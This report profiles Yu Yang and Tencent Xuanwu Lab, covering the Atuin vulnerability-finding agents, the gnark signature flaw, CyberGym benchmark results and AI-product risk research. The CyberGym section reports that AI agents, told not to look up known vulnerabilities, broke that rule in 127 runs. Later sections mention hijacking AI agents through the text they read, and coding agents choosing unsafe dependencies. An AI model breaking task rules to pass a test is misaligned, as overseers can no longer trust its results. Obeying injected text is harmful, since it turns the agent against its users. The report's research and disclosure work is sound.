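In the same interview, Yu discussed a flaw that let an attacker take full control of Apple's M1 MacBook Air within seconds. Before that computer went on sale, the lab had found the flaw in software that Macs and iPhones share. It then confirmed that the new model was vulnerable too.

LenOracle, a 2025 study by the lab and a group at Tsinghua University, is closer to BadTunnel. Guancheng Li of the lab explains that 4G, 5G and Wi-Fi encrypt data but do not hide its length. An attacker who combines those lengths with the normal behaviour of address translators and internet connections can work out enough to insert forged data without breaking the encryption. In tests on a commercial 4G network and on Wi-Fi, the researchers delivered a fake text message and planted false entries in a device's stored DNS records.

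## AI research at Xuanwu Lab and Yu's views on security

Yu told Ng that the lab chooses projects for their value to Tencent and to society, and is willing to work in unfamiliar fields. The lab spends 60% of its effort on Tencent's business, and most of that work is not public. The other 40%, which includes BadPower, goes to problems that matter outside the company and accounts for most of the lab's public work.

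Before committing to a project, the team studies its feasibility, which Yu called the most crucial step. It then reviews progress regularly and stops work that isn't making progress. Yu claimed that the lab had chosen the wrong direction only "0.5 times" since its founding. The half refers to a project that fell short of its goal. The lab then published a post explaining why the idea was unfeasible, and a paper at a top conference later cited the post. This is Yu's own count, and it is probably generous, since it may leave out projects that the team dropped at an early review.

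The lab's published work has since moved heavily towards AI. Of the ten posts on Tencent Xuanwu Lab's Chinese news feed between December 2023 and February 2026, eight involve AI. In January 2024, Guannan Wang and Guancheng Li described a language model that investigates alerts from the security software on a company's computers. Such software follows fixed rules and raises many false alarms, and specialists who can tell real alerts from false ones are expensive. Wang and Li wrote that the lab had been studying AI for security since before ChatGPT came out.

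### How Atuin looks for flaws

Atuin (阿图因) is the lab's AI system for finding vulnerabilities automatically. The name is probably a joke, since Great A'Tuin is the turtle that carries the world in Terry Pratchett's Discworld novels and Xuanwu is the tortoise of Chinese myth.

Atuin consists of several AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in many steps using tools such as a code editor or browser. According to Tencent Xuanwu Lab's *Tencent Xuanwu Atuin AI on CyberGym* (2026), one agent manages the others. It divides the job into stages, such as reading the code, reasoning about a possible flaw, building an exploit and checking the result, and gives each stage to a subagent with suitable skills. It also records which guesses have failed and what evidence is still missing, so that later attempts can build on earlier ones.

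The subagents follow written procedures based on how human experts work. To verify a suspected flaw, an agent first learns how the program runs, then confirms that its test input reaches the suspect code, refines the input, and finally judges whether the evidence is good enough. Much of this is meant to keep agents on task, because a large program may crash in many ways and an agent looking for one bug can easily settle for a different one nearby. Each agent also keeps a to-do list, and automatic checks remind it of the procedure when it stalls or drifts.

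Atuin can work on source code, compiled programs and the JavaScript that websites send to browsers. The lab's description doesn't include running costs or a false alarm rate, which a company would need to know before relying on the system.

### The flaw in gnark

Atuin's best-documented find is CVE-2025-57801, a high-severity flaw in gnark, a software library for zero-knowledge proofs. Such a proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. For example, a payer could prove they own a valid digital coin without showing which one.

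The flaw was a missing check on digital signatures. In the affected schemes, a signature contains two values, R and S, and S is a whole number. The arithmetic that verifies S wraps around, like hours on a clock, after a fixed number called the order. Adding the order to S therefore gives the same result, so anyone with one valid signature can make another this way. Software can prevent this by accepting S only if 0 ≤ S < order. Versions of gnark before 0.14.0 lacked this check, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-57801 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database.

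A second valid signature is harmless in many systems, but it can allow double spending in a private payment system. Such a system has to block repeat spending without learning which coin was spent. It can do this by computing a one-time tag from the coin's secret data and rejecting any tag it has seen before. If the tag is computed from R and S, the altered signature produces a new tag, and the same coin can be spent again. According to NVD, the double-spending risk applies only to protocols that work this way.

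Because of that limit, using gnark doesn't by itself expose a project to double spending. This applies to the project of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which the headline of the lab's November 2025 article advertised as using the same library. The flaw's severity also depends on the assumptions. Intruder's *CVE-2025-57801* (2025), a page from a security company, lists scores of 8.6 and 9.1 out of 10 on two versions of the standard scale. The lower score assumes that an attacker needs local access, and the higher that an attack can come over a network.

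Tencent Xuanwu Lab dates the discovery to August 2025, and the flaw was added to the public catalogue on 22 August. The lab reproduced it with two groups at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, the GOSSIP laboratory and the team of Professor Yu Yu (not Yu Yang), so the reproduction was not independent. The fix in gnark is better evidence that the flaw was real. The lab's own account is the source for the claim that an AI system found the flaw and for how much human help it had.

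The find is impressive because a missing range check of this kind does not make a program crash. Fuzzing, the usual automatic method, feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs and checks for crashes, so ordinary fuzzing would have missed it. Finding it required understanding what the code was supposed to guarantee.

The gnark article is by Guancheng Li, Xiaolin Zhang and "Yang Yu", who is almost certainly the founder. Two of the lab's AI papers, *Hide and Seek (HaS)* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) and *Universal and Context-Independent Triggers for Precise Control of LLM Outputs* (Liang, Li and Yu, 2024), list a Yang Yu whose Tencent address begins with "tkyu", which combines Yu's nickname and surname. Guancheng Li also co-wrote the second paper. The gnark article therefore shows that Yu was still publishing with the lab in late 2025, but not what he contributed to building Atuin or to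 this discovery.

### The CyberGym results

CyberGym is a public benchmark that tests whether an AI system can reproduce known vulnerabilities. It draws on about 1,500 flaws that fuzzing found in real software. In the standard version, the system receives the vulnerable source code and a short description of the flaw, and must produce an input that triggers it. The input counts only if it crashes the vulnerable version of the program but not the repaired one. This is easier than finding an unknown flaw in one important respect, because the system is told that a flaw exists and roughly what it is.

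Tencent Xuanwu Lab reported in July 2026 that Atuin had completed 1,265 of 1,506 tasks, or 84.0%. Atuin was running on GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, which also trades as Z.ai. Zhipu had reported 68.7% for the same model in Claude Code, a general coding agent from the American company Anthropic. Atuin therefore failed on about half as many tasks (16.0% instead of 31.3%).

Because the model was the same, something else must account for most of the 15.3-point gap. The lab plausibly credits Atuin's manager, procedures, skills and tools, but it did not switch these parts off one at a time, so its results do not show which of them helped. It also did not run Claude Code itself under matching conditions. One attempt by Atuin could include several agents, many trial inputs and an internal review, and the lab had added a debugger to the test environment. If Zhipu's run had less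 time or fewer tools, some of the gap comes from effort and equipment rather than better organisation.

The agents also had internet access, and the lab told them not to look up known vulnerabilities but did not block them. It used AI models to review every successful run, discarded 127 attempts that had broken the rule, and ran those tasks again. (It also repeated 162 attempts after technical failures, which is harmless.) Even if the lab had scored all 127 as failures, Atuin would still have had at least 1,138 successes, or about 76%, well above 68.7%. A manual check of 50 runs that the models had passed found no more cheating, though a sample that small could miss a problem affecting a few percent of runs.

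The lab also had to correct its first result of 85.1%. After talking to the CyberGym team, it found that part of the run had used feedback from the repaired version of the program, which the rules don't allow. It replaced that feedback with an internal AI reviewer that checks whether a crash matches the description. The final score is more believable because the lab published the correction and the rerun counts.

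Two weeks later, Tencent Xuanwu Lab's *Xuanwu Atuin AI on CyberGym* (2026) reported a score of 84.8%, or 1,278 of 1,507 tasks, with the newer GLM-5.2. This time the lab blocked web searches. The score did not drop, so forbidden lookups had probably contributed little to the earlier result. The lab called the 0.8-point increase "a modest but meaningful gain", but with only one attempt per task, a difference that small could be luck.

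CyberGym's flaws are old and public, so a model may have learned about them in training, and blocking searches cannot remove that knowledge. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was, at its release, probably the most capable open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), but measured it well below Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on a new programming benchmark of its own. Memorised answers could likewise inflate CyberGym scores. This matters less for the comparison between Atuin and Claude Code, because both ran the same model.

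Newer models soon matched Atuin's score. According to *顶级白帽跳槽智谱，用AI挖微软漏洞，微软还得说谢谢* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, Zhipu reported a CyberGym score of 84.5% for GLM-5.3 in August 2026, compared with 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 83.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Atuin's design had given an older model a lead of perhaps a few months. CyberGym may also be getting too easy to separate the best systems. On ExploitGym, another security benchmark, GLM-5.3 completed 105 tasks with a two-hour limit and GLM-5.2 only 29, a far larger difference than CyberGym now shows.

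Zhipu named Xuanwu Lab and Yu's former employer, NSFocus, among its security partners for GLM-5.3. The partners tested the model's safety and helped apply it to real software. After an initial screening, Zhipu counted 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, 1,097 of them critical or high in severity. It is unclear how many of these Xuanwu Lab found or how many the projects' maintainers have confirmed. In October 2026, Microsoft credited newly reported flaws to "Yuki Chen using GLM from z.ai", according to 爱范儿. Chen had reconstructed Yu's "God Mode" attack in 2014.

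### Research on the risks of AI products

The lab also studies how AI products create new openings for attackers. Most of this work belongs to Yu's colleagues.

Tianchu Chen's article on "ghost dependencies", published on 28 February 2026, concerns coding agents that plan and write software largely by themselves. Most programs rely on other people's code, known as dependencies, and a flaw in a dependency becomes a flaw in the program. Programmers used to choose dependencies themselves. Chen tested widely used coding agents and the models behind them. Tencent Xuanwu Lab's introduction to the article reports that these agents and models commonly make unsafe decisions, some of which have lasting, hidden effects on the software supply chain. For example, an agent might pick an outdated dependency with a known vulnerability, and a user who didn't choose it would have little reason to check it.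 The problem gets worse as people read less of the code that AI writes.

In a white paper of 2 February 2026, Guancheng Li and Zheng Wang examined the browsers that AI companies run on their servers. When someone asks an AI assistant to look something up, one of these browsers often opens the page. A malicious page that breaks into a home browser endangers one person's computer, but the same attack on a server puts the attacker inside a data centre, possibly close to internal systems and other customers' data. Li and Wang tested several large AI products and concluded that the usual defences, installing updates promptly and running the browser in a sandbox, are not enough on these servers. They recommend removing browser functions that attackers could use and isolating the browser while it runs, and they released an open-source tool, SEChrome, to help with this.

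AI tools can also have ordinary vulnerabilities. In January 2026 Tencent Xuanwu Lab announced CVE-2025-67303, a flaw in an extension for ComfyUI, a graphical program for building AI workflows. The flaw let a remote attacker take over the server without an account, and the developers have since fixed it.

At Black Hat in August 2025, Jiashuo Liang and Guancheng Li showed that attackers can hijack AI agents through the text the agents read, building on the 2024 paper they wrote with Yu.

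Yu had a more prominent role in Hide and Seek, a 2023 paper by Chen and colleagues on which he is corresponding author. It describes a way to protect the privacy of people who send personal or business text to services such as ChatGPT. A small model on the user's device first replaces names, dates, places and similar details. In one example, it changes an FBI investigation in Washington to a CIA investigation in New York City. The service's large model then translates or polishes the altered text, and a second small model on the device restores the real details.

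The researchers also trained a model to attack the scheme by reconstructing the original text. Replacing details with plain labels such as "organisation" resisted this attack better than inventing substitutes, but it removed more of the meaning when the large model had to classify the text. The results are hard to put in everyday terms because the measure compares whole texts, including words the scheme never hid. Those words can also be revealing. The researchers acknowledge that verbs and sentence structure stay visible, and that the method doesn't suit factual questions, where the answer depends on the real name.

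### Yu's public statements

Yu made his clearest general statements about security in the interview with Ng around the end of 2020. Ng reminded him of a line he had once quoted from the martial-arts novelist Woon Swee Oan, that even the most skilled person cannot hold off an assassin who is patient and ruthless enough. Yu replied that people judge a system's security as it is now, but an attacker who gets in after three months or two years has still won. In that time, new flaws and methods can appear, or the attacker can get in through a supplier. In his view, the hardest part of defence is keeping a system secure over a long period, not reaching a high standard once.

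For example, a single thorough inspection would not have protected a company from BadTunnel, an attack that Yu thought of years after engineers had designed the Windows features it exploits.

Yu was cautious about whether anyone can say a system is secure enough. He said the protection a company needs depends on how much it interests attackers, and that even a small cryptocurrency business can be a very attractive target. He also thought that Chinese companies spent a smaller share of their IT budgets on security than Western ones.

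When Yu was asked about a COVID-19 patient in Chengdu whose personal details had spread online, he first blamed the people who leaked them and their organisations' management. He added that technology could reduce the number of people who see such data. Courier firms had begun to hide details on parcel labels, and ride-hailing drivers no longer saw passengers' phone numbers. Hide and Seek later applied much the same idea to AI services.

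Yu said quantum computing was no cause for alarm, but that the switch to new encryption had to come early. A practical quantum computer could break RSA, a widely used encryption method. Researchers were already developing post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist such machines, but attackers can store encrypted data now and decrypt it when the machines arrive. If a hospital's records must stay secret for twenty years and a suitable quantum computer is fifteen years away, records sent today with the old encryption are already at risk. Yu concluded that someone has to predict when the machines will arrive, and that the switch must happen far enough ahead for data encrypted the old way to lose its value by then.

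Guancheng Li discussed that prediction in a November 2025 lab article on how far quantum computers are from breaking RSA-2048, a common form of RSA encryption. The article gives Li's forecast, not Yu's.

Yu said much less about AI. When Ng asked what the next ten years would bring, Yu answered that security follows digital technology, as it had followed users from desktop computers to phones and the cloud. He said that if the next decade moved toward 5G, AI and internet-connected devices, security would develop around them. This was about two years before ChatGPT's release, and he didn't predict that AI would find vulnerabilities or attack systems by itself.

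In another answer, Yu argued that many IT jobs can be broken into parts and run like manufacturing, but that security often requires a view of the whole, which makes veteran engineers irreplaceable. Atuin breaks vulnerability research into stages and gives each one to a specialised agent. Its success suggests that more of the work can be divided up than Yu's answer implied. However, its procedures come from experienced people, and its manager agent exists largely to keep track of the whole problem.

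Yu does not discuss AI risk, flaws found by AI or AI agents at length in any well-known later interview or talk. He may have done so on Weibo or Zhihu, the Chinese social networks where, according to Ng, he had tens of thousands of followers. The closest thing to a later position is a 2024 warning he signed with Liang and others that attackers could take over the decisions and actions of AI agents.
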